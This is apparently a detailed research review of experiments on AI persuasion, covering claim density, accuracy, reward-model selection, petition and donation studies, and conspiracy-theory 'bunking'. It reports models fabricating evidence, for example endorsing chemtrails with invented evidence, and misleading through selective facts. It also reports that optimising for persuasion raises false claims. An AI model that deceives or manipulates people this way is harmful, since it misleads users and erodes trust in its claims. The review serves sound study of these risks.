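The AI models ranged from more accurate than the human groups to far less accurate, so a higher error rate is not a general feature of AI persuaders. But a persuader with a lower error rate can still state more falsehoods if it makes more claims. An AI that makes 37 claims in a conversation and gets 90% of them right makes about four false ones, while a debater who makes three claims can make at most three false ones.

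The AI in this example also makes about 33 true claims, so its listener hears far more good information. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasive AI could therefore leave citizens better informed, if it is accurate enough. They add that much human political advocacy is already selective or misleading, so the overall effect depends on whose persuasion the AI replaces.

If true and false claims persuade equally well, the effect of making an AI honest depends on whether it replaces its false claims with true ones or just omits them. Suppose 30% of a model's 37 claims are false. If it replaces them, its persuasive effect should stay the same. If it omits them, it makes only 26 claims and would lose about 1.3 pp, based on the earlier figure of 2.6 pp per halving. An honest AI could therefore be less persuasive even if people find true claims just as convincing as false ones.

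It may also be hard to replace the false claims with true ones. A model arguing for a weak position may run out of relevant facts, and any that remain may be less striking than a made-up claim. The association between claims and persuasion is based on the claims the persuaders made, so we can't tell from it how persuasive a model would be if it replaced its false claims with facts it hadn't used.

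Randomly assigning accuracy would settle this. Researchers could have the same model argue for the same policy with the same number of claims and words, sometimes using only verified claims and sometimes including a fixed share of false ones. This would largely remove the mediation problem that VanderWeele describes, because chance would determine whether participants heard more or fewer falsehoods. Without this experiment, the accurate and inaccurate claims in these conversations may differ in ways that hide a real effect of truth. For example, a model might make its boldest false claims mainly to participants who are hard to persuade, which would make false claims look less persuasive than they are.

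### People rarely felt lied to

Participants seem to have been bad at noticing false claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with how much participants felt the partner had lied to them (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). If participants couldn't tell false claims from true ones, they had no reason to respond to them differently, which would explain why accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

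Quiz takers grew warier of a model's wrong advice, but many of their questions were about familiar facts. A participant discussing pensions is unlikely to notice that a figure for government spending is a third too high.

The correlation probably understates how often people noticed errors. A participant who spots a wrong number might consider it an honest mistake and not feel lied to. Errors by the fact-checker would also push the correlation toward zero. Still, if falsehoods had regularly made participants suspicious, some sign of it should have appeared.

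The AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand (5.4 percentage points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Better-informed people may have caught more of the AI's errors, or they may already have heard its true claims. These explanations have opposite implications for whether falsehoods matter, and the figures are compatible with either.

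These results suggest that participants responded about as strongly to apparent evidence when it was wrong as when it was right. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, who says that if fact-based persuasion works, this is good news about human reasonableness. He is right that being persuaded by evidence is better than being persuaded by flattery or a trick, but people's willingness to update on facts is useful only to the extent that the claims they are given are accurate.

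### Changing minds and getting people to act

The evidence linking claims to persuasion comes from experiments on attitudes, but the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. The researchers told the AI to share concrete facts about what donations achieve.

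Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. The AI's lead of 10.8 pence (confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1) shows that its advantage extends beyond changing survey answers, at least when the stakes are small. The canvassers' effect is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.0 to 12.8 pence, so the ratio of the two effects is much less reliable than the difference between them.

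However, more claims don't necessarily get more people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in which AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on topics such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to the persuasive AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 pp in the first experiment and 19.7 pp in the second.

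The researchers compared telling the model to provide information about the issue, which greatly increases the number of claims it makes, with telling it to persuade in other ways. In the first experiment, the information instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 standardised units, compared with 0.07 for the other instructions, but it raised the signing rate by about the same amount (12 percentage points, compared with 13). In the second experiment, it was the least effective of eight strategies at getting people to sign, raising the rate by 16.2 percentage points. The most effective strategy, which let the model combine all the others, raised it by 23.7 points.

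Similarly, in conditions where participants said they had learned more, the AI changed attitudes more (r = 0.87 in the first experiment) but didn't get more signatures (r = −0.15). It mostly changed the attitudes of people who hadn't supported the cause, while most of the signatures it gained came from people who already did. People who already agree with a petition may need a reason to sign it now rather than more facts about it.

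Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing (0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second). With so few conditions, there could still be a moderate relationship. For the first experiment, the same standard calculation as before gives a range of about −0.47 to 0.55. The strategies in the second experiment also differed fairly little in how many signatures they produced, which left less variation to predict. Providing information still worked, though less well than the alternatives.

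The petition experiments had no human persuaders, so they can't show why AI outperforms canvassers at getting people to act. They do show that a model can get people to act without relying on many claims. Asking people to plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 percentage points, and making small requests before larger ones raised it by 20.6 points. A persuader can use either technique while making very few checkable claims.

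## Why do methods that make models more persuasive also make them less accurate?

In the contest with experts, the AI persuaders followed an instruction to provide information. That instruction came from the 2025 study, in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared ways of making models more persuasive. Several effective methods also made the models' claims less accurate. The errors look more like a side effect of making many claims than a source of persuasion, but the one experiment that tested this directly barely changed how many false claims people heard.

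### Three experiments with 19 models

The researchers ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. The persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The 76,977 participants reported in the study were 42,357 different people, because many took part in more than one experiment.

The 19 models ranged from a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. In each persuasive conversation, the model received one of eight prompts, chosen at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The information prompt told it to present plenty of facts and evidence. Others told it to use stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing, a technique called deep canvassing.

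The study assigned prompts to models at random, so it can show that a prompt changed a model's persuasiveness or accuracy, but not whether one change caused the other.

### Checking 466,769 claims

GPT-4o extracted every checkable claim from 668,823 messages in the persuasive conversations, which produced 466,769 claims, or about five per conversation. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim's accuracy and gave a short justification with links to its sources. 81% of the claims counted as accurate.

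To test this system, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to assess 198 of the messages. The system's results correlated closely with the fact-checkers' average, at 0.87 for the number of claims in a message and 0.84 for their accuracy. The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated less closely with each other, at 0.67, partly because averaging two people's ratings cancels some of their individual errors.

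The test has two weaknesses. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of the most accurate models in the study, so we don't know how well the system judged claims by less accurate models. The researchers also chose messages ranging from very inaccurate to very accurate, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve because a message full of errors is easy to tell from one with none.

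### More facts and more errors

The information prompt was the most persuasive of the eight. On average, it was 2.29 percentage points more persuasive than the basic prompt (95% confidence interval 1.84 to 2.75), an increase of 27%. It also lowered accuracy. The table compares the results for the four models in the third experiment under the other seven prompts and under the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Persuasive effect (pp) |
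|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 |

Every model became more persuasive and less accurate. When Grok-3 received the information prompt, more than half of its claims were inaccurate.

In the second experiment, GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56%. That was 16 points lower than in the third experiment, even though the prompt was the same and the number of claims was almost the same. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was also 11 points less accurate with this prompt in the second experiment than in the third. Something other than the prompt must have differed between the experiments, perhaps how the models ran or how the system rated their claims, so comparisons within one experiment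 are more trustworthy than comparisons between experiments.

Across the eight prompts, claim density and persuasion were strongly correlated (0.77), but the estimate is imprecise because there were so few prompts (interval 0.09 to 0.99). Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 pp more persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). In a separate analysis, claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the study's conditions, and 75% among models whose general training came from commercial developers.

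The 0.30 pp gain per claim is an average, and extra claims seem to add less persuasion once a model is already making many. In the third experiment, models made about 17 more claims per conversation with the information prompt than with the basic one. At 0.30 pp each, these would add 5.2 pp, but the actual gain was 2.8 pp. The later contest with experts seems to show the same pattern, since each doubling of the number of claims was associated with about the same increase in persuasion.

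The kind of claim matters too. In the third experiment, models prompted to show that other people already agreed with the policy made 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as with the basic prompt, but were 0.9 pp less persuasive. Deep canvassing produced only one to three claims per conversation and still moved people by about 7 pp on average, so a good part of a model's persuasive effect doesn't require many claims.

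### Picking the most persuasive reply

The researchers also tried persuasion post-training, which is extra training or response selection meant to make a model more persuasive. The more successful method used a reward model, a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

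For two of Meta's Llama models, the reward model added 2.32 percentage points (pp) to a persuasive effect of 7.3 pp. The smaller Llama, which can run on modest hardware, saw its effect rise from 5.9 pp to 9.0 pp, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 pp and raised the number of claims by 1.15 per conversation.

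Those extra claims can't explain most of the gain, because at 0.30 pp each they would add only about 0.35 pp. The reward model must have picked replies that were more persuasive in other ways, such as by using more relevant facts or answering the participant's objections better.

How much accuracy fell also depended on the model. In the third experiment, which used OpenAI's and xAI's own models, the reward model increased persuasion by 0.80 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 0.30 points, too little to distinguish from no change (−1.08 to 0.47). The abstract's claim that accuracy fell systematically wherever persuasion rose is therefore too strong.

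A second method, by contrast, trained the Llama models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but didn't significantly increase persuasion (0.26 percentage points, p = 0.23). Many of the conversations available for this training came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than Llama, so the Llama models may have picked up some of its accuracy.

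The largest accuracy loss came from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025, in which the researchers had no part. The newer version was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI's training methods are not public, so it's impossible to say what caused either change or whether both had the same cause.

### The most persuasive combination

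Someone who wanted to win an argument would combine every method that works. To estimate the effect of doing so, the researchers used machine learning to predict which combinations of model, prompt, post-training and personal information about the participant would be most persuasive. They then looked at the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness. To avoid overstating the effect, they made each prediction with a machine-learning model that had not been trained on that conversation.

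| | Average condition | Most persuasive combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive effect | 9.4 pp | 15.9 pp |
| Effect on people who initially disagreed | 15.2 pp | 26.1 pp |
| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Inaccurate claims | 16% | 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about 1 false claim in an average conversation and about 7 in the most persuasive ones. The number of accurate claims also rises, from about 5 to 16, so the totals alone can't show whether the accurate or the false claims persuade people.

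### Competing explanations

At least three explanations could account for the trade-off, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| False claims persuade better than true ones. | Telling a model to fabricate makes it more persuasive. Replacing a true claim with a false one increases the effect. |
| Models run out of accurate claims. | A model gets less accurate as it makes more claims, and this happens later if it knows more. False claims have no special power. |
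| Selecting for persuasion ignores truth. | Errors increase if they happen to accompany whatever persuades people, and otherwise don't. |

More than one of these explanations can be true. For example, a reward model that favors long, detailed replies might lead a model to keep adding details after it has run out of accurate ones. The explanations differ most in their implications for an honest AI. Banning false claims would remove the AI's most persuasive claims if falsehoods persuade better, but only the weaker claims in a long list if the model has merely run out of accurate ones.

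### Telling a model to make things up

The second experiment included a direct test of whether fabrication helps. The researchers told the larger Llama model either to provide information, as before, or to provide information and use fabricated claims. If false claims persuade better, the model should have been more persuasive with the second instruction.

Telling a model to fabricate claims did not make it more persuasive. It was 0.73 percentage points less persuasive than one without that instruction, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.157), and its share of accurate claims was 2.51 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues treat this as some evidence that false claims are a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it.

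The evidence is weaker than it seems, because the instruction to fabricate barely changed what participants heard. Models in that experiment made about nine claims per conversation with the information prompt, so an extra 2.5% of claims being false amounts to roughly one more false claim in every five conversations. Even if replacing a true claim with a false one added a full percentage point of persuasion, more than three times the average effect of a claim, the expected gain would be only about 0.2 pp. The experiment's margin of error was about 1 pp, so it could easily have missed a large advantage for false claims.

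Llama may have mostly ignored the instruction. Its accuracy may also have had little room to fall, since about a quarter of its claims were already inaccurate when it was told only to inform. Or it may have invented claims that the fact-checking system missed.

The result is more useful as a test of the instruction. The confidence interval runs from −1.74 to 0.28 pp, so a campaign using this model would have gained at most 0.3 pp by letting it fabricate.

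### Comparing conditions with more and fewer false claims

The study also has indirect evidence from all of its conditions. For each experiment, the researchers fitted this equation to the average results:

attitude change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

Here b is the change in attitude that goes with one more accurate claim. An additional inaccurate claim adds to both counts, so it goes with a change of b + c. This means c is the change that goes with replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one. If false claims persuade better, c should be positive. The researchers analyzed the first experiment's two rounds of conversations separately.

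| Conversations | One more accurate claim (b) | One more inaccurate claim (b + c) | Difference (c), with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, first round | 1.21 | −2.24 | −3.45 (−4.05 to −2.86) |
| Experiment 1, second round | 0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 (−4.07 to 3.66) |
| Experiment 2 | 0.49 | 0.14 | −0.35 (−0.89 to 0.18) |
| Experiment 3 | 0.31 | 0.01 | −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08) |

The difference is negative in all four cases, and clearly so in two. None of this suggests that false claims persuade better. In the third experiment, they seem to have added nothing.

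But the conditions differed in more than their claims, and −3.45 is far too large to be the effect of a false statement on a listener. That round included very small Qwen models that were generally weak. The smallest moved people by only 1.2 pp, and just 40% of its claims were accurate. Including such models makes errors look unpersuasive, even if the errors didn't cause the models' failure to persuade.

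Grok-3 may have had a similar influence on the third experiment. With the information prompt, Grok-3 and GPT-4.5 each made about 16 accurate claims per conversation, but Grok-3 made about 19 inaccurate claims and GPT-4.5 made about 6. Grok-3 was 3.7 percentage points less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Its roughly 13 additional inaccurate claims may not have made it more persuasive, or it may have argued less well.

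In the later contest with experts, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. False claims had no advantage over true ones in either study, but the results differ on whether false claims persuade at all. If they add nothing, as in the third experiment, an AI could drop them without becoming less persuasive, even if it didn't replace them with true ones.

### Do models run out of accurate claims?

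The results for the information prompt fit this explanation well. The more claims the prompt added, the more accuracy fell. With the prompt, GPT-4.5 went from about 6.8 accurate claims out of 8.3 to about 16.1 out of 22.3, so roughly 9.3 of its 14 additional claims, or 66%, were accurate.

| Model | Claims added by the information prompt | Accuracy of the added claims |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8 | 82% |
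| GPT-4.5 | 14 | 66% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 18 | 54% |
| Grok-3 | 22 | 28% |

(These figures are approximate, because the study averages accuracy by conversation rather than by claim.)

The three models that made the most claims each made between 16 and 17 accurate ones, although their totals ranged from 22 to 35. We'd expect this if a model can find only a limited number of true and relevant things to say about a typical policy in a nine-minute chat. With only three models, it could also be a coincidence.

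Results from models of different sizes point the same way. The researchers gave a group of openly available models the same general training, so that they differed mainly in size. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to build a model was associated with increases of 1.8 percentage points in persuasion and 5 percentage points in the share of accurate claims. Larger models generally know more facts, so they should be able to make more claims before they run out of facts to use. These results are also the clearest sign that a model can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate.

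However, the information prompt might make a model less accurate even if the model doesn't run out of facts. The prompt probably changes what kind of claims it makes. "31% of nurses leave within five years" is easier to get wrong than "Many nurses leave the profession early" because the number has to be right. A model that makes vague claims under one prompt and cites statistics under another would be wrong more often with the second, even if it made only one claim each time. The fact-checking system might also give low scores to true but obscure statistics that it couldn't find online.

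Comparing early and late claims from the same conversation would help to separate these possibilities. If models run out of accurate things to say, their early claims should be accurate and their later ones increasingly wrong. If precise claims are the problem, even the first statistics should be prone to error.

### Does selecting for persuasion cause the errors?

The reward model was trained only to predict how much opinions would change, so a reply's truth influenced its score only insofar as truth had affected participants' opinions. If participants in the training conversations responded to an impressive invented figure just as they would to a real one, nothing in the training would have led the reward model to score the invented figure lower.

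This account probably explains why nothing in the process corrected the errors, but it doesn't fully explain where they came from. The information prompt lowered accuracy by much more than the reward model did, even though a prompt involves no selection. Imitating persuasive conversations does select for persuasion, but it made the Llama models more accurate.

The extra claims that the reward model favored could explain the Llama models' loss of accuracy. The models started with about five claims per conversation, so the 1.15 additional claims would produce the whole 2.2-point drop if they were a little over 60% accurate. That accuracy is well within the range for the claims that the information prompt added.

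Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies were more consistent. Choosing the best of 12 similar replies changes little, which may explain why the reward model reduced these models' accuracy only slightly and increased their persuasiveness less. A reward model that could choose between replies written under different prompts would have more varied replies to choose from, and could favor fact-heavy ones much more strongly. The researchers expect this to be more persuasive. Judging by the results of the information prompt, it would probably also be less accurate.

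### Errors in election campaigning

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mixture of facts and errors in experiments during elections in three countries, including the United States and Poland. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people chatted with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

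Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the models made inaccurate claims even though the researchers had told them to be respectful, focus on facts and tell the truth. It also reports that fact-based arguments persuaded people more than discussion of the candidates' personalities, which agrees with the British finding that information persuades best.

Nature Asia (2025) reports that models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary on the study, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute this kind of imbalance to differences in what the models have learned. If a model has learned fewer accurate arguments for one candidate, it will run out of them sooner when arguing for that candidate.

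The models may also have learned errors from human-written text that were more common in one side's campaign material, and then repeated them. A politically biased fact-checker would produce this pattern too, although it would have to show the same bias in three countries.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes AIs as "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying". Comparing the two sides can't establish this, because the models argued for different candidates and tried to win over different voters. A less accurate model might do just as well because its audience was easier to persuade. Participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, which may have made them more skeptical than they would be in an ordinary chat.

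### Newer models

The models in both sets of experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate current models are. A model that knows more, or looks things up as it argues, should be able to make more claims before its accuracy drops. But newer models may also make more claims. In the later contest with experts, the unconstrained AI made about 37 claims per conversation, more than the average for any model given the information prompt in the 2025 study's third experiment.

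## What happens when a model is told to use only true claims?

When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to fabricate, its accuracy barely changed, so the test couldn't show much about whether falsehoods persuade. Costello and colleagues instead had a model argue for conspiracy theories, first with permission to lie and then with instructions to use only true claims. The restriction cut the model's share of false claims by about three-quarters and its persuasive effect by about 60%. However, about half of the drop in persuasion came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory. The restriction had little effect on the model's arguments against conspiracy theories.

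### Four experiments on uncertain people

In the experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. Common choices included the Kennedy assassination, the origins of COVID-19 and election fraud. A language model checked each description for whether the person was really unsure, and the researchers kept only people who rated the theory's likelihood between 25 and 75 on a 0–100 scale. They then randomly assigned each person to chat with an AI that argued for the theory ("bunking", in the paper's terms) or against it ("debunking"). After sending up to ten messages, the participant rated the theory again.

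Recruiting people who were unsure makes it easier to compare the effects of arguing for and against a theory. If believers had heard the case against their theory and skeptics the case for it, any difference between the effects might have come from the people rather than the arguments. Recruiting unsure people also avoids the ceiling that complicated the quiz results. In the first experiment, the average rating before the conversation was 55, which left plenty of room for ratings to rise or fall.

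An automated fact-check of participants' descriptions of the theories classified 91% as false and 2% as true, with the rest in between. Arguing for a theory therefore almost always meant arguing for a false conclusion.

### Persuasion when the model could lie

The first experiment used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that lacked nearly all the usual safeguards, and the second used the standard version. In both, the instructions explicitly allowed the AI to lie and invent evidence. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, with 95% confidence intervals.

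| Model | Participants | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 1,092 | +13.6 (12.2 to 15.1) | −12.1 (10.1 to 14.1) |
| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | +11.9 (10.3 to 13.4) | −12.9 (10.8 to 15.0) |

Arguing for the theory and arguing against it were about equally effective. In the second experiment, arguing against it was 1.0 point more effective, with an interval from 3.6 points more to 1.7 points less. These results are compatible with the truth having a small advantage, but not a large one.

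OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference to whether the model argued for a conspiracy theory. When told to argue for one, it attempted to persuade 97% of the time in both experiments. Costello and colleagues measured this with a method from *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), in which a second language model judges the latest message in light of the conversation so far. A message counts as an attempt if it appears to aim at shaping someone's beliefs or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. They applied the method to the model's first substantive reply, because later replies depend more on how the participant reacts.

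The average change was similar whether people heard the case for or against a theory, but the spread of individual changes differed. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory more often produced a small increase in belief, which suggests that many people came away thinking there might be something to the theory, but fewer were convinced.

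Participants also wrote mock social media posts. Arguing against the theory greatly improved the posts, while arguing for it had little effect. A small increase in belief may not be enough to make someone promote a theory in public, especially if they worry about looking foolish.

The lack of a clear advantage for truth may also depend on how uncertain participants were. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss some of their answers with an AI that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants got no feedback on their answers, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Across these experiments, truth had an advantage only among people who were already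 very confident in their answer. The conspiracy experiments excluded people with strong views, so they could easily have missed such an advantage.

The abstract also reports that participants found the pro-conspiracy AI more informative and collaborative than the AI that argued against the theory. The detailed results of the first two experiments support this. In the first, for example, participants rated the strength of the pro-conspiracy AI's arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the other AI. But a paragraph that pools the experiments reports the opposite result, so this finding needs clarification before anyone relies on it.

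### Did the truth constraint work?

The third experiment, with 818 participants, used standard GPT-4o again. The researchers now told the model to use strong evidence and every persuasive tool available "without lying or inventing evidence", even if the conspiracy it was arguing for had never happened. They gave it this instruction whether it was arguing for or against the conspiracy.

The conversations averaged about 35 claims each. Many were background or commentary, so the researchers focused on the 12 or 13 per conversation that were concrete, checkable and relevant to the theory. False claims in the table are those that scored below 40 out of 100.

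| Model | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against | Average score, arguing for | Average score, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 26.5% | 11.8% | 65.0 | 77.2 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 22.8% | 4.5% | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Standard GPT-4o, truth constraint | 5.9% | 4.0% | 85.6 | 89.9 |

The constraint mostly worked, reducing the share of GPT-4o's claims that were false on the pro-conspiracy side from 22.8% to 5.9%, close to the level on the other side. This 16.9-point drop is far larger than the 2.5-point change that the instruction to fabricate produced in Llama. Many of GPT-4o's earlier falsehoods were therefore avoidable.

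The constraint did not eliminate false claims. With about 12 relevant claims per conversation, a 5.9% rate of false claims means roughly two false claims for every three conversations. The fact-checking system may have wrongly flagged some of these, and it would also have missed some real falsehoods.

The size of the change also reflects the model's instructions, which permitted lying in the second experiment and forbade it in the third. An ordinary chatbot usually has neither instruction. Its arguments would contain fewer deliberate falsehoods, so a truth constraint might change them less.

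### A loss on one side only

When the model was told to use only true claims, arguing for the theory raised belief by 4.55 points (2.5 to 6.6), down from 11.9 without that instruction. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 10.98 points (8.7 to 13.3), which was not significantly different from the 12.9 points without the instruction.

The researchers recruited participants separately for each experiment rather than randomly assigning them to the constrained or unconstrained model. The third group might therefore have been harder to persuade, but that should have reduced the model's effect by similar amounts in both directions. The effect of arguing against the conspiracy theory fell by 1.9 points, which could be chance, while the effect of arguing for it fell by 7.4. The difference is a loss of about 5.4 points specific to arguing for the theory.

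This asymmetry makes sense because the model already made few false claims when it argued against the theories. On that side, 4.5% of standard GPT-4o's claims were false, and the constraint lowered this to 4.0%. The version without safeguards offers a more informative comparison. When it argued against the theories, 11.8% of its claims were false, but it lowered belief by 12.1 points, about as much as the standard model did. Extra falsehoods don't seem to have helped the model persuade people of true conclusions, although the two versions may have differed in other ways.

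### Two reasons for the fall

The constraint also sometimes changed which side the model argued. When told to argue for a conspiracy theory, it failed to do so in 14.8% of conversations (about 60). Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations, about as much as when the model was told to argue against it. An earlier version of the paper reports that the model often began by arguing for the theory but ended up arguing against it as it introduced accurate facts.

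In the remaining 85.2% of conversations, the model did argue for the theory and kept 64% of the standard model's effect, which works out at about 7.6 points. Combining the two groups gives

0.852 × (0.64 × 11.9) + 0.148 × (−14.4) = 6.5 − 2.1 = 4.4 points

This is very close to the 4.55 points the researchers found. The difference could come from rounding or from the few conversations in which the standard model didn't argue for the theory either.

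The constrained model's effect was 7.4 points smaller, about half because it sometimes didn't argue for the theory and about half because its arguments were weaker when it did. If it had argued for the theory every time with an effect of 7.6 points, the loss would have been 4.3 points, so the conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory account for the other 3.1. If we instead first remove those conversations' contribution from the standard model's effect, the failures to argue account for 3.9 points and weaker arguments for 3.5.

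The right measure of the AI under a truth constraint (A_h in the dependence share) depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know what an honesty rule would do should use 4.55, because the rule's effect includes models abandoning false theories. The better figure for judging whether falsehoods make arguments persuasive is 7.6, because a model that changes sides provides no evidence about that. Neither figure is enough to calculate the dependence share, because the experiments had no human persuaders.

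The 7.6 figure is also much less reliable, because the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results and the conversations in it are a selected group. GPT-4o probably argued for a theory more readily when it could find facts that seemed to support it. The conversations in which it didn't argue for the theory may have involved the weakest theories. If so, leaving them out makes truthful persuasion toward false conclusions look more effective than it is.

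Costello and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by also generating the model's reply to the opposite instruction. They could then limit the comparison to theories that the model would argue both for and against. In the earlier version of the paper, arguing for a theory in this matched set under the constraint was 3.2 points less effective than arguing against it (0.2 to 6.1). The truth therefore seems to have had an advantage even when the model argued as instructed, although the interval only just excludes zero.

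Errors by the automated judge are a smaller concern. Its classifications matched human judgments 84% of the time in a validation test, so it probably misclassified some conversations. But if most of the 60 or so conversations had really contained arguments for the theory, belief would not have fallen by 14.4 points in them. Because the judge assessed only the first reply, it could still have missed conversations that began with an argument for the theory and drifted later, which would have lowered the 7.6-point estimate.

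### Were the false claims doing the persuading?

When arguing for the theory, the model told to use only true claims was about a third less persuasive than the standard model. The obvious explanation is that it could no longer use its most persuasive claims, though that would be a little surprising given the numbers.

The standard model made about 2.9 false claims per conversation (22.8% of 12.6 relevant claims), and the constrained model made about 0.7 (5.9% of 12.0). These are rough estimates because the claim totals are averages for both sides. The constrained model therefore made about 2.2 fewer false claims and was 4.3 points less persuasive, a difference of about 2 points per false claim. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study, each additional claim was associated with only 0.30 percentage points more persuasion.

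A few false claims may have been that powerful. An AI that cites a made-up leaked document might not need 20 facts about aircraft to convince someone who suspects a government plot. In one published conversation, a participant rated the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behavior at 49. After standard GPT-4o endorsed the theory and supplied several pieces of fabricated evidence, the rating rose to 99, an effect that no true fact about chemtrails could have had.

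The instruction could also have weakened the arguments by making them more cautious. A model told to be accurate may write that the evidence "suggests" a cover-up rather than proves it, or mention the official explanation before questioning it. The average score of its claims rose from 67.5 to 85.6, which is more than removing a few outright falsehoods would normally produce. So many claims that were merely doubtful must also have become more accurate, and participants might have found the more accurate versions less striking.

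The model made almost as many relevant claims with the constraint as without it, so it doesn't seem to have responded by saying much less. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of accuracy better than the contest with experts, where a limit on length and speed removed both true and false claims. It still doesn't isolate accuracy completely, because it didn't hold the tone and strength of the arguments constant.

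This result may be consistent with the finding that fabrication didn't help Llama. Llama's arguments were about political issues, where most positions have some facts in their favor. A false conspiracy theory has far less true evidence behind it. Falsehoods could therefore help a lot in arguing that an election was stolen, but hardly at all in arguing that the pension age should rise.

### The most accurate conversations

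Falsehoods were not necessary for raising belief in a conspiracy. Costello and colleagues divided the pro-conspiracy conversations in each experiment into four equal groups by the average accuracy of their claims. Belief in the theory rose even in the most accurate group. In the earlier version of the paper, the increases were 13.4 points for GPT-4o without safeguards, 9.7 for the standard model and 8.2 for the constrained one.

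The first of these figures is almost identical to the average for that experiment, but this doesn't show that accuracy made no difference, because people who had the most accurate conversations had often chosen different theories from everyone else. The accuracy of the AI's claims varied by topic, and a theory with more real evidence behind it is both easier to support with true claims and easier to believe. Such a theory could produce accurate conversations and large increases in belief even if accuracy contributed nothing to the increases.

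A high average can also hide a few falsehoods. A conversation with eleven accurate claims and one invented confession would score well, even though the confession might account for most of the persuasion. The finding is therefore better evidence that persuasion doesn't require many false claims than that it requires none. The researchers think the constrained model was paltering by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out context.

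### Four newer models

The fourth experiment compared newer models from four companies, with their standard safeguards in place and, as in the first two experiments, permission to lie. When the researchers told them to argue for the conspiracy theory, the models behaved very differently.

| Model | Developer | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 40.7% | +23.2 |
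| Grok 4 | xAI | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 3.6% | Mostly argued against the theory |

GPT-5.2 was the only model that mostly argued against the theory despite its instructions, so its low share of false claims (3.6%) is not an example of honest persuasion toward a false conclusion. That share is close to GPT-4o's 4.5% when GPT-4o was told to argue against the theories.

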